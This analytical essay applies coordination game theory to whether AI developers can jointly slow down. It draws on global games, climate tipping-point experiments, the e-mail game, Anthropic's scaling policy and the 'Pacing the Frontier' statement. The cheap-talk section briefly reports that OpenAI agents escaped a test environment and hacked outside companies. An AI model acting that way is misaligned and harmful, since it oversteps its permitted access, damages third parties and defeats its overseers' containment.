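The argument from rank holds for any n, so it still applies when there are only a few AI developers. Their inequality is a more serious problem, because the formula (k − 1)/n treats them as interchangeable. Oyama (2024), in *Global Games*, describes a more general game, studied by Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003), in which players can have different payoffs and more than two actions. According to Harrison, in *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes*, only one equilibrium survives even with many players and actions, as long as the actions are strategic complements. However, the threshold is no longer simply (k − 1)/n, and it can depend on how the errors are distributed. Heinemann cites a finding by Corsetti and colleagues that one large, well-informed trader makes a currency attack more likely. A leading AI developer that slowed down might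 likewise make a joint slowdown more likely.

Developers also don't start from a flat prior. This hardly matters when the errors in their readings are very small, because the evidence outweighs their prior beliefs, but it matters when the errors are larger. Suppose two developers both initially believe that θ is probably near 0, with a standard deviation of 1. If their readings have an error of 0.1, the threshold for slowing down is 0.52 instead of 0.5. If the error is 0.5, each slows only at a reading above 0.73, because it partly discounts its own alarming evidence and expects its rival to have seen something milder. *Multi-Agent Coordination under Poisson Observations* (Vasconcelos and Touri, 2025) drops both the flat prior and the bell curve in a model applied to bacteria, whose signals come as counts of molecules. It shows that threshold strategies can still form an equilibrium with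 finitely many players, although the exact threshold is hard to compute.

Developers may not share a prior. *Investor Sentiments* (Izmalkov and Yildiz, 2008) shows that when players start from different beliefs, what each thinks of the others' outlook can change the outcome even as uncertainty about the facts vanishes. In the game with two developers, the threshold equals the probability that a developer at the threshold assigns to its rival seeing less danger than it does. This is 0.5 if neither considers itself more worried than the other, and 0.7 if each thinks there is a 70 percent chance that its rival is less worried. A company that believes it takes safety more seriously than its competitors may be in the second position.

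Developers can tell each other what they have seen, but each has an incentive to exaggerate the danger. Morris and Shin consider two players who can announce what they saw but can't prove it. If neither benefits from the other's cooperation unless it cooperates too, both can tell the truth and reach the best outcome. But if each gains a little whenever the other cooperates, each wants to exaggerate, and there is no equilibrium in which both are completely honest and reach the best outcome. AI developers are in this second situation, because a rival that slows down competes less strongly and creates less risk. Talking can still help somewhat, but a developer has reason to discount a competitor's warning.

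Developers in the model also choose only once, but real ones can change their pace every month and watch what the others do. Morris and Shin accept that repeated play often lets people do better, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms sustain pacing for that reason. But repetition also weakens the model's prediction. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007) found in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* that more than one outcome can again be stable when players learn from earlier failed attempts. If nobody slows for several months, each developer learns that the others have not seen enough to alarm them, which may discourage it from going first. A single threshold for leaders and laggards is probably too simple as well. In the repeated game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an unsafe move advances a player 1.5 steps and a safe one only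 1, and players who fell behind were more inclined to take risks.

A failure of strategic complementarity, the assumption that slowing becomes more attractive as more rivals slow, would damage the argument most. The assumption could fail once most rivals have slowed, because the remaining developer could then easily take the lead. Morris and Shin show that a failure away from the threshold need not matter. If the failure occurs at the threshold, some kinds of error in the private evidence eliminate the equilibrium. With better-behaved errors, a condition weaker than complementarity preserves one symmetric threshold equilibrium but does not rule out other patterns of behaviour. Hoffmann and Sabarwal (2018) extend the method to games that mix complements with substitutes (actions that become less attractive as others take them), but only under an additional condition.

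The argument also needs a level of danger at which slowing down is worthwhile even if everyone else races. Fudenberg and Koh's model has one, but in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, racing is the best reply to racing at any level of danger. Without such a level, the elimination that runs down from 1 never starts, and universal racing remains stable even when θ is very high, so the formula would be too optimistic about slowing down.

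Finally, much of the evidence about AI is public. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* reports the criticism that economic activity usually produces public information, such as market prices, which people can use to coordinate. AI developers may be able to use benchmark results and model releases in the same way. If this public information is precise enough, both racing and slowing can be stable again.

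### The nearest models of AI developers

Nobody appears to have published a global game about AI developers. The formula above applies a general result from economics to them, and nobody has tested whether they behave that way. The closest models of AI races leave out part of the problem. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) studies when two countries would choose a moratorium, but treats the harm from a disaster as an objective number and leaves differing beliefs about it to future work. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, attributes racing to the prize for arriving early and to the part of the risk that each developer imposes on others. In an illustrative calculation, three developers race through the period of fastest progress in 18 months. A common rule would stretch it to 69 months, and restraint by only one developer would achieve much less.

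*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* comes closest to a global game, although its abstract doesn't describe it as one. In the model, two developers each have a private warning system and decide whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show each other their evidence. Both set their threshold for acting too high because they fear losing their place in the race, so even compelling warnings don't lead to joint action. Disclosure doesn't easily solve this, because a developer that shows only its most alarming evidence loses its rival's trust. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

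## Find out whether doubt about the danger or doubt about others is the obstacle

A developer that keeps racing may doubt that the danger is great enough to justify slowing down, or that its rivals would slow down too. Economists call doubt about the facts fundamental uncertainty, and doubt about what other people will do strategic uncertainty. Better measurement of the danger reduces fundamental uncertainty, while reducing strategic uncertainty requires publicity, so that each developer knows what the others know, and commitments that make their behaviour easier to predict.

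Suppose that a slowdown works only if two developers, A and B, both slow down, and that A's tests have made it certain that θ is 0.4. A gains 0.4 by slowing if B slows too and loses 0.6 if B races, so it should slow only if it thinks B is at least 60 percent likely to slow. A thinks there is a 70 percent chance that B has found the same danger, and an 80 percent chance that B would slow if it had. That puts the chance of B slowing at 56 percent, so A races. More tests wouldn't change A's mind, because it is already certain of the danger. But if a monitor published the finding, A would know that B had seen it, and the chance of B slowing would rise to at least 80 percent.

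Now suppose B has bound itself to slow if A does, but A thinks θ is equally likely to be −0.5 or 0.4. A's average gain from slowing is −0.05, so it races again. A firmer promise from B wouldn't help, but a test that revealed θ would. A would slow down if θ were 0.4 and race if it were −0.5, in which case racing would leave both developers better off.

The two doubts are harder to separate in practice, because doubt about the danger can increase doubt about others. In Szkup and Trevino's experiment, students with poor information about θ also became too pessimistic about their partners.

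### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Whether people cooperate can depend on what they are uncertain about. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that people cooperated to avoid a climate catastrophe even when they were unsure how much damage it would do, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the tipping point was.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested how much uncertainty about the tipping point it takes to undermine cooperation. They divided 500 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions, and another €20 to cover possible losses. A student's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought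 paid €0.05 to each member of the group. But if the group bought fewer chips than the tipping point required, each member lost €15.

Some groups knew they needed exactly 150 chips. Others knew only a range, from which a computer drew the number at the end, with every number equally likely. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged their own contribution. Everyone saw these pledges, but nobody had to keep them. After five practice rounds, the groups played once for real.

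| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 condition each had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. In the three conditions with wider ranges, only one of the 30 groups reduced its risk at all, by 7 percent.

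The reason is the incentive to free ride. If a group needs 150 chips and is contributing exactly 150, a student who holds back one €1 chip saves €0.95 (€1 minus the €0.05 the chip would have returned) but loses €15. So nobody wants to hold back if the others are contributing, which makes this a stag hunt.

If the tipping point lies anywhere between 140 and 160, one missing chip raises the chance of catastrophe by only one in 20. Holding back a chip therefore costs a student €0.75 on average, which is less than the €0.95 saved. The other nine students also lose an average of €0.75 each, but the student who holds back the chip doesn't bear that loss. Every student has the same incentive to hold back, so the group is in a prisoner's dilemma. If the range is 145 to 155, a missing chip raises the chance by one in ten and costs each student €1.50 on average, so contributing is still worthwhile.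 The incentive changes at a range of 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips, and the groups' behaviour changed where the theory predicted.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't have this effect. Suppose the tipping point is exactly 150 but the loss is equally likely to be €5 or €25. A student who holds back the last chip still causes the catastrophe for certain, and the average loss is €15. The incentive is the same as before, at least for someone who cares only about the average loss. *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) derives both results in theory.

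Publicity couldn't have helped the groups with wide ranges, because everyone already knew the range and could see everyone else's pledge. The students lacked a reason to contribute even when they expected others to. So a public warning that AI-driven acceleration will become dangerous "at some point" could be common knowledge among developers and still leave each of them wanting to go a little further.

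### Does this apply to AI?

Nobody knows how much acceleration is too much. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks, has a threshold for AI that automates research. The company considers the threshold crossed if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of progress and further acceleration looks likely. In July 2026, Anthropic revised this definition for the second time in four months and wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Even a perfect definition would only determine when Anthropic should take stronger precautions, and a catastrophe could become possible before or after that point.

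Developers could easily have the same incentive to free ride. Suppose they know only that the dangerous point is somewhere in the next 24 months of full-speed progress, with every month equally likely. One more month of racing then carries about a 4 percent risk of reaching it. A developer will take that risk if the month's lead is worth more to it than 4 percent of what it would lose in a catastrophe. If it knew that the danger began in month 12, it would have a strong reason to stop at month 11.

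But the size of the loss matters as much as the range. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, a loss of €95 instead of €15 would have made contributing worthwhile even with a range of 100 to 200. A chief executive who believes that a catastrophe would kill everyone may consider the loss large enough to justify cooperating even if the tipping point is uncertain. One who thinks mostly about the company's profits probably won't, because the company can't lose more than it has.

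The students also agreed on how bad the catastrophe would be on average, whereas AI developers may disagree about whether there would be one at all. The finding that uncertainty about damage is harmless doesn't cover that kind of disagreement. And the students knew the odds, which nobody knows for AI. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some experiments find that groups do worse when the odds are unknown, while others find no significant effect.

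Third, the students chose only once, while developers can watch one another and respond. This should help, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but an experiment with repeated choices is only mildly encouraging. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played in groups of six for ten rounds. Each started with $40, could contribute up to $4 a round toward a group target, and lost 90 percent of what was left if the group missed it. Some groups knew the target was $120. Others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and some of these got an unexpected warning in round six that narrowed the range.

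A warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 didn't help, while one that narrowed it to between $108 and $132 increased cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, but not reliably. Better evidence about AI-driven acceleration would also arrive after years of racing, so this game is a closer comparison than one in which people have precise information from the start. The results suggest that modest improvements in measurement may achieve nothing. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that where uncertainty stays large, countries need ways to enforce cooperation, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

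### Three questions for developers

A monitor could find out which doubt is the obstacle by privately asking each developer's leaders three questions. How likely is a joint slowdown to leave you better off? How do you think each of your rivals would answer that question? What would you do if you could verify that all of them had slowed down?

| Would a joint slowdown help? | Would rivals agree and slow? | What if all rivals slowed? | Obstacle | Remedy |
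|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | Depends on the danger | Fundamental uncertainty | Better measurement |
| Yes | Doubtful | We would slow | Strategic uncertainty | Publicity and commitments |
| Yes | Yes | We would race | Incentives | Penalties, or evidence precise enough to change the incentives |

The answers are most useful together. Suppose four leaders each put the chance that a joint slowdown would help at 80 percent, but each guesses that the others would say 30 percent. They are wrong about one another, so publishing the four answers might do more than another year of testing. If they instead guess 80 percent, they already understand each other and publication would add little. It also helps to ask what each leader would do if all rivals but one slowed, because a developer that insists on unanimity is much harder to bring into a slowdown.

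It's worth asking developers what they believe about the danger and about their rivals, because their choices alone don't show which they are misjudging. But developers have an incentive to exaggerate the danger, so a monitor would also have to compare their answers with their actions.

### What developers have said

Developers have already answered some of these questions in public, in most detail in version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026. Earlier versions said that Anthropic would stop training or releasing models if it couldn't keep their risks acceptably low. Version 3 promises a delay in only two situations, both of which depend on competitors. Both also concern "highly capable" models, which at the time meant models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

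In one of these situations, Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the other, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

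Anthropic makes no such promise for the case in which several developers are close together and some are careless. The policy's stated reason is that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The July version says that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but does not commit to it.

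Judged by the three questions, this looks like strategic uncertainty. Anthropic thinks the danger calls for precautions across the industry, expects rivals may not take them, and says it would take them if its rivals did. If every developer adopted this policy, there would be two stable outcomes, as in a stag hunt. Either all would be careful and each would have to remain so, or all would be careless and none would have to delay. The policy also requires evidence about all relevant competitors, and Anthropic admits it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

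Other developers have made similar statements. An Anthropic executive defended the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the head of Google DeepMind had expressed similar concerns. Sam Altman said in July that pacing AI as it gets more capable was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios. The employees who signed that month's statement wrote that competitive pressure prevents any company from slowing alone.

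It's odd that all these people, and those who endorsed Amodei's September essay, are still racing if they mean what they say and believe each other. They may not believe each other. They may be worried about competitors who have said nothing similar, especially in China. Or they may agree that AI is dangerous but not on when a slowdown should begin, which would bring back the problem of the unknown tipping point.

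### Are these statements cheap talk?

Developers who promise to slow down if others do may also not mean it. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if making it requires no sacrifice and doesn't bind the speaker. Cheap talk can still be informative in some games. When the tipping point was certain or nearly so, the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment mostly used pledges to signal what they intended to give, and most kept them. When it was more uncertain, they said they had made their pledges mainly to get others to contribute. A promise to slow down if others do is therefore most believable when developers would want to keep it.

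Anthropic's record gives sceptics some support, because the company dropped a promise before the promise had required it to pause. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent ones. They think an actual pause would have been a credible signal that the company took the risks seriously. On balance they still prefer the new policy, because it is more honest about what Anthropic will do. They also mention the argument that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force a pause.

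A company in a stag hunt would have dropped the promise if it had lost confidence in its rivals, but so would a company that had never intended to keep it. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and hacked at least two outside companies, OpenAI paused its own model training, according to Altman. So at least one developer will stop for a while without waiting for others when the danger is immediate and its own systems are the cause. The pause is weaker evidence of what it would do to avert a shared danger that is still some way off.

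Role-playing exercises give a rough idea of how people behave when they can promise one thing and do another. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and technology companies racing towards advanced AI, and can keep some of their actions secret. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what three facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to defect.

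These players mostly knew about the risks and had just agreed to act on them, so their problem was probably incentives more than doubt about the danger. But this is weak evidence about real developers. The facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote the study, and they had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The players had no companies to lose, and the rules gave them ways to win and an explicit opportunity to cheat. All the games took place before the acceleration of 2026. The facilitators found that cheating was easier when teams had put less effort into verification, but that was a rule of the game, so it doesn't show how well verification would work between real companies.

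## How much shared knowledge joint action requires

When developers want to slow down together and the only obstacle is doubt about one another, publicity is the right remedy, but it never works perfectly. A rival may miss a report, or read it and dismiss it, so nobody can be quite sure that everyone else took it in. Computer scientists had the same problem in the 1970s when they tried to coordinate separate machines over unreliable connections.

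*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) explains the coordinated attack problem with a story about two divisions of an army, camped on hills above a valley where the enemy waits. The divisions will win if both attack at once, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by messenger, whom the enemy may catch, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will too.

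General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn, and it arrives. But A doesn't know that, so he waits for B to confirm. B's confirmation also arrives, but B doesn't know that, and he knows A won't attack without it. So B waits for A to confirm the confirmation. Each message that arrives adds one layer of knowledge, but its sender doesn't know whether it arrived. The generals never attack, even if every message gets through.

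To prove this, suppose some minimum number of messages were enough. The general who sent the last one attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals attack together or not at all, the other must attack even if it never arrived, so the last message was unnecessary. The same argument applies to each earlier message, so the generals would attack with no messages at all, even though B would never have heard of the plan. Halpern and Moses also proved, more generally, that communication cannot create new common knowledge if messages may fail to arrive. *Common knowledge revisited* summarises this result.

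A joint slowdown requires less precise timing than a coordinated attack, since it does little harm if one developer starts two weeks after the other. Halpern and Moses show that actions which only need to happen within some fixed time of each other require something weaker than common knowledge. Developers also don't need to be certain that the other will slow down, because they can decide based on how likely it is.

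### The electronic mail game

Weighing the odds does not always solve the problem, as the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989). In a version of his game for two developers, θ is equally likely to be below 0 or exactly 0.3, and only A's tests can reveal which. If they reveal 0.3, the developers' computers automatically start exchanging messages. A's computer notifies B's, B's confirms, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 10 percent chance of getting lost, and each developer sees only the messages its own computer sent and received.

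With the same payoffs as before, a developer at θ = 0.3 should slow down only if it is at least 70 percent confident that the other developer will.

If B has heard nothing, it races, because there is only a 9 percent chance that A found the danger and the message got lost. Suppose next that A has found the danger but received no confirmation. Either A's message got lost, which had a chance of 0.1, or it arrived and B's confirmation got lost, which had a chance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The chance that A's own message got lost is therefore

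0.1 / (0.1 + 0.09) = 1 / (2 − 0.1), or about 53 percent.

In that case B has heard nothing and is racing. Even if B would slow on hearing the news, A can be only 47 percent confident that B will slow, so A races.

Suppose that B has received the news and confirmed it, but hears nothing more. By the same calculation, there is a 53 percent chance that B's confirmation got lost. If it did, A is still waiting for it and therefore races, so B races too. The same argument applies to every further message, so no number of confirmations is enough. On average the computers send ten messages before one fails. By then both developers know of the danger, and each has several layers of knowledge about what the other knows, yet both race.

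Making messages more reliable hardly helps. Even if only 1 percent of messages get lost, a sender without confirmation still thinks there is a 50.3 percent chance that its own message was lost. Greater danger does help, because once θ is above 0.53, a developer can slow down with only 47 percent confidence. This threshold of 0.53 is close to the threshold of 0.5 for two developers with private readings because, in both games, a developer at the margin thinks its rival is about as likely as not to have slightly weaker grounds for slowing down than its own.

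Rubinstein called his result paradoxical, since hardly anyone would expect people to refuse to act together after a dozen confirmations. The problem arises because the exchange has no set end, so any missing reply is a reason for doubt. If both developers instead know in advance that A will send one message and B will not reply, A can be 90 percent sure that B received it, and B, if it did, knows that A found the danger. If each expects the other to slow in that case, both do, and A gains 0.2 on average (0.3 − 0.1). The developers then do better with one message than with an unlimited exchange of confirmations.

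*Faulty Communication*, which examines variations on Rubinstein's game, finds that public meetings, like messages, can fail to produce coordination when there are several players who never all meet together. AI developers who discuss a slowdown two or three at a time may therefore remain unsure whether the others will join. A single meeting of all of them might remove that doubt.

### Nearly common knowledge

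Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, define a substitute for common knowledge called common p-belief. A fact is common p-belief if each player assigns it probability at least p, assigns probability at least p to all the others doing so too, and so on without end. Players can check this without going through every level by finding an event such that, whenever it occurs, everyone assigns probability at least p to both the event and the fact.

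When A sends a single message, its arrival is such an event. If it arrives, B is certain that it did and A is 90 percent sure, so the danger is common 0.9-belief. In the endless chain, someone is always only 47 percent sure that their last message arrived, so p can't rise above 0.47 however many messages arrive.

Monderer and Samet showed that players can do almost as well as with common knowledge if p is close enough to 1. How close it must be depends on the payoffs. With two developers, p must be at least 1 − θ, because each must be at least that confident that the other will slow. The required p falls as the danger grows, from 0.9 when θ is 0.1 to 0.7 when θ is 0.3 and 0.4 when θ is 0.6, so less thorough publicity is enough.

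When more developers must act together, an announcement has to reach each of them more reliably. Suppose that five developers must all slow, θ is 0.3, and an announcement reaches each of them independently with probability 0.9. A developer that receives it can be only 66 percent sure that all four others did, which is less than the required 70 percent. To meet that threshold, the announcement would have to reach each developer with probability of about 0.915.

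A published report will reach every AI developer, but some may not believe it. A rival that dismisses the warning as propaganda is in much the same position as one that never received it. Treating the developers' chances of believing the report as independent is probably too pessimistic, because evidence strong enough to convince one developer is likely to convince others.

### Adding a public signal

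A monitor's report can also be wrong about the danger. Its precision, τ, measures its accuracy and equals one divided by the variance of the error, so an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a precision of 100. The standard way to study a public signal is the regime-change version of the global game, which Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan used in their work on repeated attempts. The game has many players, and here a slowdown succeeds if the share that slows is at least 1 − θ, where θ is the danger, so fewer are needed when the danger is greater. Each player that slows takes a fixed loss and benefits overall only if the slowdown succeeds.

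Each developer has a private reading of θ with precision τx, and all see a public reading with precision τy. There is one equilibrium if

τy / √τx ≤ √(2π), which is about 2.5.

If the ratio is larger, there can be several. To see why, let θ* be the level of danger above which a slowdown succeeds. At θ*, the share of developers slowing must be exactly large enough, and a developer whose reading is right at its own threshold must be indifferent. Combining the two conditions gives

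√τx · Φ⁻¹(θ*) − τy · θ* = a constant,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard bell curve's cumulative distribution, and the constant depends on the public reading and the cost of slowing. As θ* rises, the first term grows at a rate of at least √(2π) · √τx, while the second pulls the total down at the rate τy. If the first always outweighs the second, the left side equals the constant at only one value of θ*. If it doesn't, there may be three such values, of which the middle one is unstable.

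Suppose private errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The cutoff for public precision is then 25, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.2. A public report with errors twice as large as those in each developer's own evidence can therefore change the outcome, because every developer knows that the others are reading the same number. If the standard deviation of private errors shrinks to 0.01, that of public errors must fall to about 0.06 before a second outcome becomes possible. Better private measurement thus makes the monitor's job harder in this model. However, Szkup and Trevino's students cooperated more readily when their private readings were accurate, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on this result.

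Suppose that private and public errors both have a standard deviation of 0.1, and slowing costs half of what a successful slowdown pays. If the monitor announces a reading of 0.5, a slowdown succeeds at almost any danger above 0 when developers expect one another to slow, but fails at almost any danger below 1 when they expect one another to race. Two outcomes are possible for any reading between about 0.21 and 0.79. At higher readings, developers slow at almost any danger above 0. At lower readings, they race at almost any danger below 1, even if the true danger is higher than the reading.

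A precise public signal makes a joint slowdown possible but guarantees one only if the signal is extremely alarming. The exact cutoff comes from a model with many small players and would be different for a handful of large AI companies.

### What people treat as common knowledge

Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker tested whether people really distinguish these levels of knowledge, in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014). Participants imagined that they were bakers. They could make dinner rolls for a small, safe profit, or hot dog buns for a larger one if the butcher made hot dogs. The butcher would do so only if the price of hot dogs was high enough. APS's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, from the Association for Psychological Science, gives rounded results:

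| What the baker and butcher know | Bakers who made buns |
|---|---|
| The baker knows the price but has no reason to think the butcher does | About 10% |
| Both know it, but the butcher doesn't know that the baker does | Just under half |
| The butcher also knows that the baker knows, but doesn't know that the baker knows this | Just under half |
| Both hear it from a public loudspeaker | About 90% |

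A strict reasoner would have made rolls in all but the last case. In the second, for instance, the butcher has no reason to expect buns and so no reason to make hot dogs, and the baker can work this out. Nearly half of the participants took the chance anyway, so people act on partial knowledge more often than the theory predicts. But the loudspeaker roughly doubled the rate, while the extra layer of private knowledge seems to have made little difference. These decisions were hypothetical, and a company with billions at stake would presumably want more assurance.

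*Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) proposes that people recognise common knowledge by noticing whether an event happened in the open, much as Lewis suggested. In the first study, participants read several stories, including one about two neighbours who witness a car crash. When both characters saw an event in each other's presence, participants were on average 88 percent confident that the characters knew about it, and 73 percent confident about six-layer beliefs about each other's beliefs.

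The participants also made mistakes in the other direction. When one character had learned of the event without the other's knowledge, participants still treated beliefs of any depth as justified in 23 percent of responses. De Freitas and colleagues think that people assume everyone else knows what they know. A chief executive who has privately discussed the danger with two rivals could easily make the same mistake and believe that the whole industry shares their understanding of it.

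Michael Chwe, a political scientist, used the same idea to explain public ceremonies in *Rational Ritual* (2001). People learn little at a coronation or a mass rally that they could not learn at home, but each of them can see that the others are there. Chwe pointed out that many ceremonies take place in inward-facing circles, where people can watch one another's faces. He also found that some companies pay extra per viewer to advertise on the most popular broadcasts, because each viewer knows that millions of others are watching. These companies sell products that are worth more when others buy them too, such as a new kind of computer.

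### "Pacing the Frontier"

"Pacing the Frontier", a statement that AI company employees published on 28 July 2026, resembles one of Chwe's ceremonies. Some signers described it that way. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". The Center for AI Safety's earlier *Statement on AI Risk* was also meant to establish common knowledge, but about the risks themselves.

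The signers wrote that there was a real risk that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

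A copy of the list from that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signers, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The count reached 1,293 two days later, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to the blogger Simon Willison. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a rough estimate that the signers made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. These are small shares, but the signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

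OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI wrote that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and Anthropic said its own research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the need for such tools. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. That makes the statement better evidence of what OpenAI's management is willing to say in public, but weaker evidence of what its staff would have written on their own.

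Before July, a researcher at OpenAI could suspect that her counterparts at Anthropic and Meta were worried about acceleration. Afterwards, she could see their names beside her own colleagues' on a page they had all read. This made it common knowledge, or close to it, that senior people at competing companies considered the danger real and felt unable to slow down alone. The chief scientists who signed can no longer plausibly tell each other that they didn't know the others were worried. The anonymous signatures add less because nobody can tell whose support they represent.

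The signers did not make their thresholds common knowledge. Only 70 of the first 1,134 left a public comment, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out how much those comments differ. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good without proper care. Neither company's endorsement included a level of acceleration at which it would slow down, or a promise to do so. At θ = 0.3, a developer needs to be 70 percent confident that its rival will slow down, and signing a request for tools is weak evidence that it will.

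This vagueness was partly what it took to get so many signatures. Zvi admires the wording because it let people sign whether or not they thought the time to slow down had come. Nate Soares of the research institute MIRI, whom Zvi quotes, would have preferred an open call for the option to stop. An experiment by Lee and Pinker, which APS also describes, shows a drawback of vagueness. People read about a man who propositions a colleague, either outright or by mentioning the view from his balcony. Readers of the direct version remained certain about what each character believed the other to believe, at every layer, while readers of the hint grew less certain with each layer. "May need the option to buy time" is closer to the hint. Everyone knows that the others signed, but each signer can wonder what the others meant.

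Jeff Klingner of Google, who signed, wrote that coordination would become possible once people at the various companies, in China as well as the United States, could see that all the others also wanted to slow down. But four American companies employed 1,116 of the first 1,134 signers, and Zvi noted that SpaceXAI was conspicuously missing. Those absences matter more than another hundred names from Anthropic would to a developer that mainly fears one rival carrying on regardless.

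## Choosing an indicator of acceleration and having it checked

Developers and governments have to agree on how to measure acceleration before they can agree on the level at which they will slow down.

An indicator has to meet four conditions to support joint action. All parties must be able to observe it, since otherwise it is only a private signal. It must be hard to fake or dispute, or rivals will dismiss it. It must be timely, because developers replace their models every few months. And it must track the danger, so that a higher reading really is evidence of a higher θ. None of the main candidates does well on all four:

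| Indicator | Can all parties see it? | Hard to fake or dispute? | Timely? | Tracks the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of capability growth | Only for released models | Fairly, but the choice of tests matters | Months late without access to unreleased models | Well, but it doesn't show the cause |
| Share of research done by AI | No | No, definitions differ | Yes | Well, if it includes assistance |
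| Staff productivity reports | No | No | Yes | Poorly |
| Training compute | Partly | Fairly, at large scale | Yes | Poorly |
| External incidents | Mostly | The event is, its cause isn't | Often too late | Partly |

Capability growth is probably the best single indicator, because anyone can test a released model. But public test results can be interpreted in more than one way. Epoch AI found that reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as other models, but several other curves also fitted the data well, so it could not determine a precise growth rate. Public tests also miss the unreleased models that developers use internally.

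The share of research done by AI is more direct evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, but that share depends on what is counted as AI's work. Anthropic told METR that AI was speeding up its research mainly by assisting people, with fully autonomous work playing a smaller part. A measure that counted only autonomous work could therefore stay low while progress doubled. The amount of code produced is similarly imperfect as a measure, because coding is only part of research. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to argue that this still implies each researcher's output more than doubled, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

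Asking researchers how much faster they work is even less reliable. METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they thought it was making them faster. METR (2026) said in February that a later round probably understated the benefit of AI because more programmers refused to take part, not wanting to work without it. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for an earlier model a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae reports that METR gave these polls very little weight because people had put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster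 by the same amount.

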